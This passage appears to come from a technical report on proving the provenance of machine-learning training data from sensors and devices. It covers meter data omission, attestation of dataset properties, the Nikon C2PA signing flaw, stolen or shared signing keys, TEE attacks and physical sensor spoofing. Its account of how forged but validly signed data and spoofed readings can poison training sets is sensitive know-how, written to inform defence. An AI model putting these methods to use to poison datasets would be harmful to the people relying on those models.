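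If a model supplies the labels, attestation can show which model it was. Laminator can sign a statement that links a model, an input and an output, much as VECODI does on a small device. For small models, the attestation can take much longer than the prediction. In the tests, one prediction took 0.75 milliseconds and the attestation added about 30 milliseconds. Duddu and colleagues reduced the extra time to 0.88 milliseconds by having the TEE attest a signing key once and then using that key for each prediction. Their results table gives this overhead as 1.17%, but the times beside it work out at 117%. They also suggest attesting predictions in batches, which would suit a company that labels millions of images at once. The evidence identifies the model that made a label, but the label may still be wrong.

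### Genuine readings, misleading selection

An attacker who can't alter or invent readings may still be able to leave some out. Suppose 800 of a utility's 1,000 homes have gas heating and use 1.5 kWh on a cold evening, while 200 have electric heating and use 4 kWh. The average is

(800 × 1.5 + 200 × 4) / 1,000 = 2.0 kWh.

If someone drops 150 of the electrically heated homes from the dataset, the average falls to

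(800 × 1.5 + 50 × 4) / 850 ≈ 1.65 kWh.

A forecasting model trained on this dataset would underestimate demand by about 18%, even though every remaining reading is genuine, every signature verifies, and the hash tree is correct for the 850 homes it contains.

#### What counters reveal

Counters can expose some omissions. If each meter numbers its signed records and the dataset has records 5101 and 5103 from one meter but not 5102, a record is missing. If the utility sorts the hash tree by meter and record number, it can show an auditor this gap without sharing all the data, by showing that 5101 and 5103 are neighbours in the tree.

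A gap in the numbers doesn't show what the missing record contained or why it is missing. Meters also lose records through bad connections, and a utility may have good reason to remove a faulty one. The pattern of gaps helps narrow down the cause, because random faults shouldn't remove ten times as many records on cold evenings as on mild ones.

Some omissions leave no gap:

- If malware stops the meter from taking a reading at all, the counter doesn't move. The utility has to compare the times of the records with the schedule, since an hourly meter should produce 24 a day.
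- If the records stop at 5103, the numbers alone can't show whether the meter produced a 5104.
- If someone removes a whole meter, all its numbers disappear with it. The auditor needs a separate list of the meters that should have reported.

In the example above, all the data from the 150 homes disappeared. Only a check against the list of meters would reveal the loss, and somebody has to keep that list accurate and protect it from the attacker.

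#### Attesting the mix

Another approach is to check whether the finished dataset has the right composition. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) aims to let a company prove, without revealing its data, that a certain proportion of its records have some attribute. The work was motivated by draft laws that would require training data to represent the population.

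In their method, which doesn't use a TEE, the verifier trains many models of its own, some on data with the required proportion and some on data without it. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their first-layer weights, and applies this classifier to the company's model. The classifier makes mistakes, so they set an acceptable rate of 5% for either false acceptances or false rejections. A company that fails can ask for a cryptographic check, in which two independent servers repeat the training on encrypted shares of the data. The verifier also needs its own data from the same population, which a regulator may not have.

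Laminator does the same job more directly. A program in the TEE counts the records with the attribute and signs the result together with the dataset's hash. For 24,000 census records, hashing and signing added 36 milliseconds to a 10-second job. *ML Property Attestation using TEEs* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the system, stresses that the signed count means little without a proof of training, because the company could measure a balanced dataset and train on a different one. The verifier has to check that the same hash appears in both the signed count and the proof of training.

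In the heating example, a signed count would show that 5.9% of the homes had electric heating instead of 20%, and the regulator could reject the dataset. This only works if the regulator thinks to ask about heating. A dataset can have the right share of electrically heated homes and still contain only readings from their mildest evenings. Meters also don't measure heating type. That information comes from the utility's customer records, so an attacker could relabel some homes and pass the check.

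Akgül and colleagues build limits on the data mix into the training proof. The trainer publishes a maximum number of examples for each category, such as 600 medical ones per pass, and the proof fails if training exceeds it. These upper limits don't directly stop the trainer from leaving a category out. But if the total number of examples is fixed, capping gas-heated homes at 80% forces the trainer to draw at least 20% from other categories. The limits depend on the category tags, which the trainer also supplies.

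### What governments advise

In May 2025 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *AI Data Security*, joint guidance with international partners. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, which would include electricity utilities, to review the guidance. It doesn't impose any legal duty.

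The guidance covers three kinds of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, in which the data a model receives in use gradually stop resembling its training data. According to ExecutiveGov (2025), its recommendations include tracking where data came from, using trusted infrastructure, and authenticating trusted revisions of a dataset with digital signatures. The summary published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, adds encryption and secure storage.

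Signing revisions deals with the spreadsheet problem, because it identifies who approved each version. But a utility could sign every version of its dataset without having any evidence from the meters. The signatures would then protect the data only from the moment the utility first signed it.

The NSA and its partners issued newer guidance in March 2026, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. The guidance treats training data as one of six parts of the AI supply chain, along with models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. It is also meant to shape the questions organisations ask their suppliers, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. A utility that buys a forecaster could use the guidance to ask for the dataset's root, a proof of training and a list of the preparation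 steps.

### Robot data

It is unclear how much provenance robot-learning datasets record in 2026. Robots are a harder case than meters because their training data come from more varied sources. *Physical AI*, an October 2026 survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues, lists demonstrations on many kinds of robot, simulated interaction and feedback from real tasks. Some of the models it describes also learned from videos of people. Device attestation could cover the recordings from real robots if their hardware supported it. A simulated episode does not come from a physical sensor, so attestation can cover at most the simulator that produced it.

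Robot recordings also depend heavily on labels. Gao and colleagues say that a useful record needs the robot's observations, the commands it received and the outcome. They point out that a gripper can close without securing a cup. Attested joint readings could show that the gripper closed, but the label "success" would need separate evidence, perhaps from a touch sensor or a camera.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, compare the governance of robots with that of purely digital AI. They think traceability has to be redefined for machines with bodies, and that auditing the hardware is a requirement with no digital counterpart. They say dataset security carries over unchanged. That seems optimistic for recordings from real robots, because someone can corrupt the data at the sensor before there is a dataset to secure.

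## How can a valid signature end up on data the sensor never captured?

All the evidence linking a device to a trained model depends on the device's signature. That signature is misleading if the approved code signs something the sensor didn't capture, or if someone else gets hold of the signing key. Both have happened with commercial products without anyone breaking the cryptography.

### The camera that signed an AI-generated picture

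In August 2025 Nikon released new firmware for its Z6III camera. According to Nikon (2025), the firmware had a function that would let users prove they had taken a photo with a Nikon camera. Nikon aimed the function mainly at news organisations and other professionals who need people to trust their pictures.

The function uses C2PA, the standard that Jang's camera design also relies on. The name stands for Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a project with more than 300 members. A file that follows the standard carries a record called a manifest, or Content Credential, with three parts:

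- assertions, which are statements about the file, for example that someone cropped it;
- a claim, which ties the assertions to the signer;
- the signature on the claim.

Every manifest must list what the signer did to the file and include a hash of its contents. Anyone who receives the photo can check it with a validator, software that recomputes the hash, verifies the signature, and traces the signer's certificate to an authority on C2PA's trust list. C2PA (2025) states that a valid credential involves no judgement about whether its information is true. A valid credential supports the claims of integrity and origin, two of the four that people confuse.

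To have the camera sign new photos, a Z6III owner requested a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and loaded it onto the camera. Nikon seems to have considered editing, since it announced that pictures edited in the camera get no credentials.

The Nikon Z6III could sign images it hadn't captured because of its multiple exposure mode, which blends two or more shots into one picture. One of the shots can be a file already on the memory card, and the camera didn't check where that file came from. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes how Adam Horshack, a photographer, tested this with two of these cameras, only one of which he had set up to sign pictures. He took a picture with the other camera and had the signing camera blend it with a blank exposure. Everything visible in the result came from the camera without a certificate,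 but the picture was signed and passed an online check.

With more effort, Horshack later got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane, not a photograph of the image on a screen. The private key stayed in the camera, and the signature was mathematically correct.

### Approved code with the wrong rule

Attesting the camera's software would not have helped. The firmware was Nikon's approved version, so its measurement would have matched the approved value. A proof of execution would also have been valid, because the function ran from start to end as designed. Even control-flow attestation would probably have detected nothing wrong, because Horshack chose an ordinary menu option and the program followed a path its programmers intended.

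The missing rule concerned the inputs. An ordinary photo is

*x* = *f*(*r*),

where *r* is the data from the sensor and *f* is the camera's processing. A multiple exposure of this kind is

*x* = *f*(*r*, *s*),

where *s* is the stored file. If nobody knows where *s* came from, nobody knows where *x* came from either, however well the camera protects *f* and *r*. An output deserves no more trust than its least trustworthy input. SLAPP applies this principle when it makes the training function verify the stored readings before using them. For the camera, PetaPixel suggests either rejecting stored files without credentials or never signing multiple exposures.

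A third option is to sign the picture and describe it accurately. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls existing material that goes into a new file an ingredient. If someone makes a poster from old photos, the manifest should have an entry for each photo. A manifest that listed the stored file as an ingredient without credentials would have alerted anyone who read it. The signer can also declare that the list of actions is complete. Without that declaration, readers may assume that other edits took place.

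The same mistake could happen in a meter. Suppose a technician replaces an old meter and copies its readings to the new one so that the household's history isn't lost. If the new meter later signs everything in its memory, it will sign the copied readings too, whether or not they are accurate. The approved code includes the copying function, so the utility will prevent this problem only if someone thinks of it when deciding what the meter may sign.

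C2PA's conformance programme assesses products against security requirements. The certificate records the security level a product reached, based on its design and its state at the time of issue. A flaw found later doesn't change the recorded level. heise online's *Photo news* proposes that the companies behind the standard check one another's firmware for gaps like Nikon's, even if this delays new products. The idea has some merit, since a customer found Nikon's gap about a week after the release.

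### Why the false images kept passing

Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4, 2025 and suspended the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduces the company's notice. The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign images.

Nikon then revoked all the certificates it had issued for the function, declaring them invalid so that verifiers would stop accepting them. According to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, Horshack had argued that this would be necessary even after a firmware fix, because pictures signed through the flaw would otherwise remain valid. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that users could no longer rely on the credentials of any picture from that period. This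 included pictures by photographers who had never used multiple exposure.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* describes two gaps in revocation. First, a camera deleted its certificate only when it connected to Nikon's cloud service, so a camera that stayed offline could keep signing. Second, validators could check whether Nikon had revoked a certificate, but didn't do so by default. Horshack's false pictures failed validation when he turned the check on and passed when he left it off. He asked the developers of c2patool, a widely available validator, to make the check automatic.

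According to heise online, Nikon switched off its own online verification for all its cameras, but other sites, whose software Nikon couldn't change, continued to accept the pictures. In *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, heise online expected a final solution to need new firmware, for which Nikon had given no date.

There is still no sign of that solution. The service was still disabled in late August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Nikon released another firmware version in October, but the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) include several exposure and autofocus fixes and nothing about credentials. The delay of more than a year is odd, since refusing to sign multiple exposures sounds simple. Nikon may have found other problems.

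The practical damage was probably small, because few people used the credentials in 2025. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) brought the specification to version 2.3 in January. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* offers signing based on the same standard, for still pictures only as of December 2026. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short April paper by security researchers that summarises a longer technical study, advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. A company that selects training images by their credentials would be wise to treat a valid credential as one piece of evidence among several, and to make sure its validator checks for revocation.

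### When someone else has the key

A forger exploiting Nikon's flaw needed a camera with a certificate and had to make each picture on it, whereas someone with a stolen key needs only a computer and can sign millions of records.

C2PA lists the theft of signing keys as a threat. A thief might get a key by breaking into a signing service, stealing a user's login or stealing the device. A forger could also trick an authority into issuing one. The forged records pass every check until someone revokes the key and validators learn of the revocation. The damage is limited because the thief can only impersonate that key's owner.

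Leaked attestation keys have been a problem on Android phones for years. The TEE in an Android phone can use an attestation key to show an app, such as a banking app, that the phone's system software is unmodified. Copies of some leaked keys circulate online among people who modify their phones but want such apps to keep working. Anyone with a copy can sign evidence without access to the original phone, so a valid signature no longer guarantees that the evidence came from a genuine phone. Google publishes a list of revoked keys, but it protects only those who check it.

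#### Attacks on servers

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on the TEEs in server processors. The attacker needed control of the server's ordinary software and physical access to attach a device to its memory.

- WireTap recovered an attestation key from a server with Intel's SGX, so evidence from such a server could be forged.
- Battering RAM defeated the secrecy of data protected by SGX. It also undermined attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP, a TEE that protects whole virtual machines.
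- TEE.fail showed that servers with the newer DDR5 type of memory were vulnerable too, including those with TDX, Intel's TEE for virtual machines.

Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable if the server is in a guarded building and its operator is honest. But Laminator's attested training is meant to hold up even if the company doing the training is dishonest, and a company that keeps the server in its own building has the physical access these attacks require. A regulator should therefore ask where the server is and who can open it, as well as whether the attestation is valid.

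#### What carries over to edge devices

These attacks provide little evidence about whether a particular meter is secure. A small microcontroller usually has its working memory on the same chip as the processor, so an attacker has no separate memory module to attach a device to. Phones and vehicle computers do have separate memory chips, but their processors and protections differ from those of servers, so researchers would have to test them separately.

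APEX, SLAPP and most of the other designs for edge devices also leave physical attacks out of their threat models. But a customer who wants lower readings has years alone with the meter, and can extract its key and use it to sign invented readings on a laptop.

People who want to regulate AI through its hardware face a similar adversary. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that would report how their owners train AI models, which some owners would prefer to hide. It concludes that such chips need robust protection against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, and cites an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Expensive protection may be affordable for so few, such costly chips, but a utility with ten thousand cheap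 meters couldn't spend nearly as much on each one.

The utility's adversary is usually weaker too. A customer who extracts one meter's key can falsify one home's readings, but interfering with the sensor might be easier. Someone who wants to poison the forecast for a whole city has to extract many keys, unless the meters share one.

### One key per device, or one for many?

Manufacturers share attestation keys between phones to protect privacy, because apps could use a unique key to recognise a phone and track its owner. Android's rules therefore called for the same key in a large batch of phones, with a suggested minimum of 100,000. If that key leaks, the whole batch is affected. Newer Android phones can instead obtain short-lived certificates from Google over the internet, so they don't depend on one permanent key from the factory.

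To see the effect of sharing a signing key, suppose a utility has 10,000 meters that report every hour. On June 1 it learns that someone stole a key on March 1. In those 92 days each meter produced 92 × 24 = 2,208 records.

| | Each meter has its own key | All 10,000 meters share a key |
|---|---|---|
| Meters the thief can impersonate | 1 | 10,000 |
| Records now in doubt | 2,208 | 22,080,000 |
| Uncompromised meters that need a new key | 0 | 9,999 |

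With a shared key, about a quarter of the 87.6 million records the meters produce in a year are doubtful. C2PA warns of the same effect for media files, where revoking a key shared by several users may invalidate all their records. It recommends reusing keys as little as possible.

The privacy argument is weak for electricity meters, because the utility has to know which home a reading comes from in order to send a bill. It is stronger for a company that collects photos or location data from phones.

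Separate keys help less if someone keeps copies of all of them in one place. With the basic version of APEX, the utility would store all 10,000 meters' secret keys on its server, where one break-in could expose them. Digital signatures avoid this because the server needs only the public keys.

Separate keys also don't limit the damage from a software flaw. Nikon issued certificates to users individually, but all the cameras ran the same firmware, so it had to revoke every certificate.

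### Trusting the manufacturer

Nikon itself wrote the firmware, issued the certificates, ran a verification service and decided what to revoke. Users had to trust the same company in all four roles, and an outsider found the mistake.

Sokolov compares hardware attestation to an aircraft's flight recorder, which is credible because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it, so the airline controls neither step. An operator's own log is more like a diary written by the crew. But Sokolov admits that the hardware only shifts trust to the vendor's endorsements, key management and supply chain, and to the verifier's independence.

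If a manufacturer installs a key in each meter and keeps a copy, its staff can forge readings from any of them. It would be safer for each meter to generate its own key and send out only the public half. But someone could still use the manufacturer's certificate key to certify meters that don't exist. C2PA notes that validators may have to stop trusting an authority if it has issued keys to a malicious party. This invalidates every record that depends on that authority, including the genuine ones.

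The verifier's independence matters most when an outsider relies on the result. A utility that checks readings for its own forecaster has good reason to be strict. If it must also convince a regulator that its training data are genuine, it has some reason to be lenient, and the regulator may want someone else to check the evidence.

### What revocation can repair

Once a utility knows a key has been stolen, it can reject every new record signed with that key without the meter's cooperation. Because the utility controls its own verifier, it can avoid the problem Nikon had with other people's validators. Older records signed with the key are harder to deal with.

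Say the thief obtained the key at time *t*. A record is unaffected by the theft if

τ < *t*,

where τ is a time by which the record certainly existed. The utility can't take τ from the record itself, because the thief can sign any date. For hourly readings, it can use its own log of when each record arrived, provided that nobody has tampered with the log. For photos, C2PA uses time-stamp authorities, which sign a statement that a particular manifest existed at a particular moment. A camera without a connection has to get its time-stamp later. If it never does, nobody can distinguish a photo signed before the theft from a forgery made afterwards.

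This test relies on knowing *t*, but people usually discover when a key was misused rather than when it was stolen. If the utility sees the first suspicious record on March 1, the thief may already have had the key in January. A cautious utility would choose an earlier date for *t* and lose more good data.

A time-stamp doesn't help with a flaw like Nikon's, because the cameras could sign false pictures from the day the firmware came out and there was no earlier period when their signatures were reliable. A trusted time-stamp from August 30, 2025 would prove only that the flawed camera had signed the picture by then. C2PA's rules let a record stay valid after its signer's certificate is revoked, which makes sense for pictures signed before a theft but not for pictures signed by faulty code.

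#### If the model has already learned from the data

Revoking a key does not change a model that has already been trained. To remove the influence of 2,208 doubtful records, the utility can retrain the forecaster without them. To find them, it needs to have kept each record's evidence, or at least a note of which key signed each record. If it checked the signatures on arrival and kept neither, it may have to delete far more data than necessary.

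Federated learning makes this more difficult. Suppose the utility discovers that a meter sent a forged update in round 5. Even if the server kept that update, subtracting its share from the current model isn't enough, because the honest meters started round 6 from a model that contained it, which changed their updates too. The reliable remedy is to go back to the model from before round 5 and repeat the training from there without the compromised meter. The utility can only do this if it saved the earlier model and the other meters still have their readings.

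Discarding data can skew the dataset when many meters share the revoked key. Meters from one batch often go into the same new housing estates, where many homes may have electric heating. If the utility deletes all of these meters' records, the dataset may have too few electrically heated homes, as in the earlier example, even though every remaining signature is sound.

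## Can a genuine reading still be false?

Nikon's camera signed false pictures because its code had the wrong rule, and a thief with a stolen key can sign anything. Even if a device has neither problem and the link from its sensor is secure, someone can still get false data into the training set by changing what reaches the sensor. For example, a customer can run a cable around an electricity meter so that part of the household's current never passes through it. The meter will correctly measure the rest, and the utility will file the signed result as the household's consumption.

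### The equal-signal argument

A sensor responds to a physical signal, such as light or a magnetic field, and not to the event that produced it. Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, describe sensing as a chain that runs from an event to a signal to a reading. They study radio sensing, but the chain applies equally to cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. With attestation added, it becomes

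event → signal → reading → evidence.

Compare a real event with a staged one:

1. Someone can arrange the staged event in front of the sensor.
2. The staged event produces the same signal at the sensor as the real event would.
3. The reading depends only on the signal, apart from random noise.
4. The device computes the evidence from the reading, the code, the key and the verifier's challenge, and from nothing else.
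5. The verifier bases its decision only on the reading and the evidence.

It follows that

P(verifier accepts | staged event) = P(verifier accepts | real event).

If the utility tightened its checks enough to reject the staged reading, the checks would reject the real one just as often. Longer keys and better-tested code make no difference, because none of the premises depends on the strength of the keys or the code.

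A designer can avoid this conclusion only by making one of its premises false. Tamper-evident installation is meant to stop people from staging the event. Independent sensors, including depth sensors, make it harder to reproduce the real event's signal because the staged event has to match the real one at every sensor. Active challenges also make this harder because the correct signal depends on a random choice the device has just made. Comparing devices across a fleet gives the verifier more evidence than one device can provide.

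A false signal doesn't have to match the real one exactly. Repeated measurements of an unchanging room differ slightly because of noise, and a false signal passes if it differs from the real one by no more than that. A precise sensor is therefore harder to spoof. But real events never repeat exactly, and as Kortz and colleagues point out, two recordings of the same action differ by much more than the noise, so in practice a verifier has to tolerate a good deal of variation.

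### Staging and imitation

The cable around the meter is an example of staging. Other examples are pointing a camera at a screen and holding a lighter next to a thermometer, which Liu and colleagues mentioned. The sensor works properly in each case, so a better sensor would only measure the staged conditions more precisely. Staging often takes little skill, yet designers tend to leave it out of their threat models, as Noori and Shepherd did for SensorGuard-RV.

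Imitating a signal usually requires equipment. A radar measures distance by sending out a pulse and timing the echo. Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, describe an attacker who receives the pulse, stores it briefly and plays it back. With an extra delay τ and the speed of light *c*, the object appears

*c*τ / 2

further away than it is, so a delay of one microsecond adds 150 metres. Fang and colleagues note that similar attacks work on lidar, sonar and GPS.

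Kortz and colleagues imitated a more complicated effect, the way a moving person reflects Wi-Fi signals. A Wi-Fi receiver constantly estimates how its surroundings affect the signal, and software can use these estimates to detect walking or measure breathing rate. They placed a metasurface nearby, a panel of 256 small reflectors that a computer can switch individually. They then recorded a real event, trained a neural network to predict the panel's effect on the signal, and used it to find settings that reproduced the recording when nobody was moving.

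For one pair of antennas at one frequency, the imitation differed from the recording by about 0.02% of the signal's energy, compared with about 0.008% between repeated measurements of an unchanging scene. With 16 antenna pairs and a wide band of frequencies, the difference rose to about 0.2%, too much for the imitation to pass as a repeat of the original measurement.

Software that uses the signal is more tolerant. Three published methods for measuring breathing returned 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute for an imitation of someone breathing 10 times a minute. Kortz and colleagues also tested a classifier that correctly identified which of five activities, such as clapping and sitting down, was taking place in 92% of genuine recordings. It assigned 58% of the imitations to the intended activity when the attacker had an eavesdropping antenna in the room, and 34% when the attacker had prepared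 the imitations in a replica of the setup elsewhere. Random guessing would give 20%.

An earlier metasurface attack reproduced only the feature that the sensing software relied on, and it left an unnatural rectangular pattern in the raw signal. A company could notice this pattern if it kept the raw signals, but not if it stored only the software's conclusions. The newer imitations show no such pattern, but the attacker needs a recording of the event and a panel near the devices, and the surroundings must stay much the same. Poisoning a dataset collected from thousands of homes this way would be laborious.

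### Signals the sensor was never meant to detect

Sensors also respond to signals they weren't designed to measure. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides these weaknesses into two types. An out-of-range signal is of the right physical kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency, such as ultrasound that a microphone turns into audible speech. A cross-field signal is of a different physical kind, such as a flickering laser that can make a microphone record words nobody spoke.

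Published attacks vary greatly in how practical they are. Researchers have deceived microphones with lasers from 25 metres away and with ultrasound from about 20 metres. Radio interference attacks mostly work only at short range, and some need equipment that costs more than $10,000. Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose favourable conditions, which can exaggerate the danger. Many attacks only jam the sensor, which harms a training set less than a plausible false value would, because obvious nonsense is easier to filter out.

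Manufacturers mostly test whether a sensor measures its intended signal accurately, so these weaknesses rarely appear in datasheets. This may help explain how the faulty Dutch meter types passed inspection.

The equal-signal argument is weaker here because the physical signals differ even though the readings are the same. The sensor's designer can therefore use shielding and better filters to block the unwanted signal. Xiao and colleagues also describe adding a dummy sensor that picks up electromagnetic interference but not the quantity of interest. If the dummy registers something, the real sensor's reading is suspect. A dummy wouldn't help against the cable around the meter, because the cable causes no interference.

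### Sensors altered before delivery

*SenTrojan* describes attacks in which someone changes a sensor's analogue circuit during design, manufacture, assembly or repair. The sensor then works normally until a particular physical signal, such as ultrasound or laser light, triggers a false reading. The altered circuit acts before the sensor turns its signal into a number, so every later hash and signature covers a value that is already false.

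The researchers built two kinds of alteration. One adds a small circuit that detects the trigger and overrides the reading. The other exploits effects that the sensor's components already produce and needs at most one extra component, and in one case the researchers only lengthened a wire.

They tested 14 sensors of six types. In 50 attempts on each sensor, the trigger worked 82% to 100% of the time. Before activation, the altered sensors' output was more than 97% similar to that of unaltered sensors, and no accidental activations occurred during the tests. The table compares how unaltered and altered sensors responded to the attacker's signals.

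| Sensor | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | wrong by −2.2 to +5.6 °C | wrong by −11.6 to +27.1 °C |
| Inclination | correct | wrong by up to 159° |
| Microphone | records noise | records a spoken command |
| Infrared presence detector | correct | misses a person or reports one who isn't there |
| Brake pressure | correct | reports zero |

An ordinary factory test would probably miss such an alteration, especially if the trigger must last longer than the test. Comparing the circuit's electrical impedance with that of a trusted sample may reveal the added circuit, but a longer wire is much harder to detect. Shielding can keep the trigger from reaching the sensor, and checks against other sensors may expose the false reading.

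None of the 14 was a current sensor, so the results don't show how easily someone could alter an electricity meter this way. A dishonest supplier could alter thousands of sensors at once, but someone would still have to send the trigger to each of them. In some designs, each sensor needs only one trigger, because it keeps reporting the false value until someone resets it.

### Magnets on the gearbox

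Lorry drivers have deceived an authenticated sensor by much simpler means. EU law limits how long lorry and bus drivers may drive without rest, and a tachograph records when the vehicle moves. The EU made digital tachographs compulsory for vehicles registered after 1 May 2006. In these, a motion sensor at the gearbox sends data to a unit in the cab. The sensor and the unit authenticate each other, according to a certification document on sec-certs. A 2012 report by the EU's Joint Research Centre on the system's cryptography covers how they are paired.

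Some drivers put a magnet on the tachograph's sensor. Commercial Motor, a trade magazine, reported that a British court fined a driver £200 in October 2009 for doing this. The tachograph had shown the driver at rest while the vehicle was moving. The magnet stopped the sensor from detecting movement but did not affect the encryption, so the cab unit received an authentic message that the vehicle was standing still.

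Police and inspection bodies estimated that magnets and similar devices accounted for about 30% of tachograph offences, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011), though the Commission had no firm figures on the number of cases. About 40% of tachograph fraud involved driver cards, for instance when someone drove on another person's card. The card was genuine and the record of the journey could be accurate, but the record named the wrong driver, which would be a false label for a model that learns about individual drivers.

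From 1 October 2012, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* required new tachographs to check the motion sensor against at least one independent source of information about the vehicle's movement. It also required the motion sensor to be immune to magnetic fields or to react to them in a way that made the cab unit record a fault.

The rules left gaps. The tachograph must record a conflict if the motion sensor reports zero speed while another source shows movement for more than a minute. If the sensor reports a speed that is too low but not zero, recording the conflict is optional. The conflict record is stored in the cab unit, not on the driver's card, so a company that trained a model on card data would never see it. Owners could also keep using tachographs installed before the change. According to the 2011 assessment, the new requirements would make manipulation more complicated "but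 not impossible". A later generation, the smart tachograph, added a connection to satellite positioning, according to EU Monitor.

### A room full of genuine phones

With phones, a deceiver may not need to touch the sensor. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described the system Google used to train models on Android phones, including keyboard models. Google wanted phones to take part anonymously, so it could not check who owned them. It used Android's remote attestation to help ensure that only genuine phones and apps took part.

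Bonawitz and colleagues claimed only "some protection" against poisoning through compromised phones. They also mentioned content farms, which could steer a model using uncompromised phones, but explicitly left this problem out of scope. In such a farm, paid workers might type the same phrases into hundreds of phones. The software would be approved and the touches on the screen would be real, but the text would misrepresent how people ordinarily write, and attestation provides no evidence about that.

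Attestation does make a farm more expensive. One computer could otherwise pretend to be thousands of phones, but attestation requires a real phone for each participant, unless the farm has a leaked attestation key. At $50 for a used phone, 1,000 participants would cost $50,000. Google's server also chose a few hundred phones at random for each round, out of perhaps tens of thousands available. A farm with 1% of the available phones would supply about three of every 300 participants. Whether three are enough to do damage depends on the model and on how the server combines the updates.

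*Project Florida* (2023), another federated learning system, also requires an attestation certificate before a device can join a training task. It accepts integrity checks from Google and Huawei. These checks assess the device's hardware, software and configuration, so a farm of unmodified phones should pass.

Google's newer system uses attestation in the opposite direction. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that phones now upload encrypted training data, which only approved programs in the server's TEEs can decrypt. The phone checks which programs are approved before it uploads. This protects the phone's owner but gives Google no evidence that the typing is representative. Google's staff also can't read the uploaded data to look for signs of a farm, so any such check would have to run inside the TEE, as part of an approved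 program or of additional code that the program may load.

### Adding independent sensors

A second sensor makes deception harder. Under the tachograph rules, a driver who uses a magnet to tamper with one sensor now also has to falsify an independent source so that the two agree.

Electricity meters could use the same idea. Suppose a meter had both a Rogowski coil and a current transformer, and the household used 1 kWh. Under interference like that in the Dutch tests, the coil might report 3.76 kWh and the transformer between 0.9 and 1.1. The utility could discard the record because the readings differ, even without knowing which was right. But if a customer runs a cable around the meter, the diverted current bypasses both sensors, and both report the same false figure. A second sensor exposes a false reading only if the cause doesn't affect both sensors in the same way, and using a different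 type of component doesn't guarantee that.

Xiao and colleagues describe other ways multiple sensors can fail. Interference that travels along a power cable can reach all of them. Software that combines readings from several sensors into one estimate may also rely heavily on a single sensor. When a car's lidar and motion sensors are uncertain, its estimated position can depend mostly on GPS, so sending false signals to the GPS receiver may be enough to corrupt the estimate. They also rate redundant sensors as expensive to install and maintain.

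A company collecting driving data could store each sensor's attested reading separately and reject records in which the readings disagree. But even without an attack, sensors probably disagree most often in heavy rain or tunnels, so a strict rule would remove many of the difficult examples needed to train a driving model.

Fang and colleagues point out that an anomaly detector trained on ordinary journeys will accept any sequence of readings that could have come from one. If a car drives along the high street while false readings describe a plausible trip down a parallel road, the detector won't flag them. They instead predict each sensor's next reading from earlier readings that the system accepted, and reject readings that stray too far from the prediction. In their tests, this worked almost as well as knowing which sensors were under attack, provided the attacker didn't know the method.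 Further checks limited the damage from attackers who did know it, but slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack. The method would probably be less useful if someone had deceived all the sensors from the start, because the predictions would then rest on false readings.

#### Depth data against photographs of screens

A camera pointed at a screen can record a convincing image of a street, but a depth sensor beside it will measure a flat surface where there should be buildings at different distances. To pass both checks, an attacker has to build a three-dimensional scene or spoof the depth sensor as well.

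A small scene is cheap to build. An actor who pretends to fall has the right shape and distance from the camera, so depth data can't distinguish the act from an accident. The depth check also has little value when the real subject is flat, such as a printed page, or beyond the sensor's range. Attackers can also target the depth sensor itself, since the delayed playback that Fang and colleagues describe works on lidar too.

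### Challenging the physical world

The utility's nonce stops a meter from sending an old signature, but it doesn't affect the current in the wire. Some sensors can put a similar challenge in the physical signal they emit. A lidar, for example, can vary its pulses unpredictably and accept only echoes that match, so an attacker's prepared recording will be rejected. For Wi-Fi sensing, Kortz and colleagues suggest hopping to frequencies that the metasurface can't control.

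Xiao and colleagues rate such randomisation as cheap to install and maintain, with a moderate effect on system performance. It forces the deceiver to respond in real time instead of playing a recording, which requires faster equipment. The radar attack shows that this is possible, because playing back each pulse as it arrives also copies its random pattern. Even so, the deceiver can't send back a pulse before receiving it, so a device 50 metres away can imitate an object at 60 metres but not one at 40.

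To be useful as evidence for training data, the signed record should show which challenge the device used and whether the response matched. Challenges don't help against staging with real objects, because a cardboard pedestrian reflects a random pulse just as it would any other pulse. They are also hard to apply to sensors that only receive signals, such as thermometers.

### Sealing the installation

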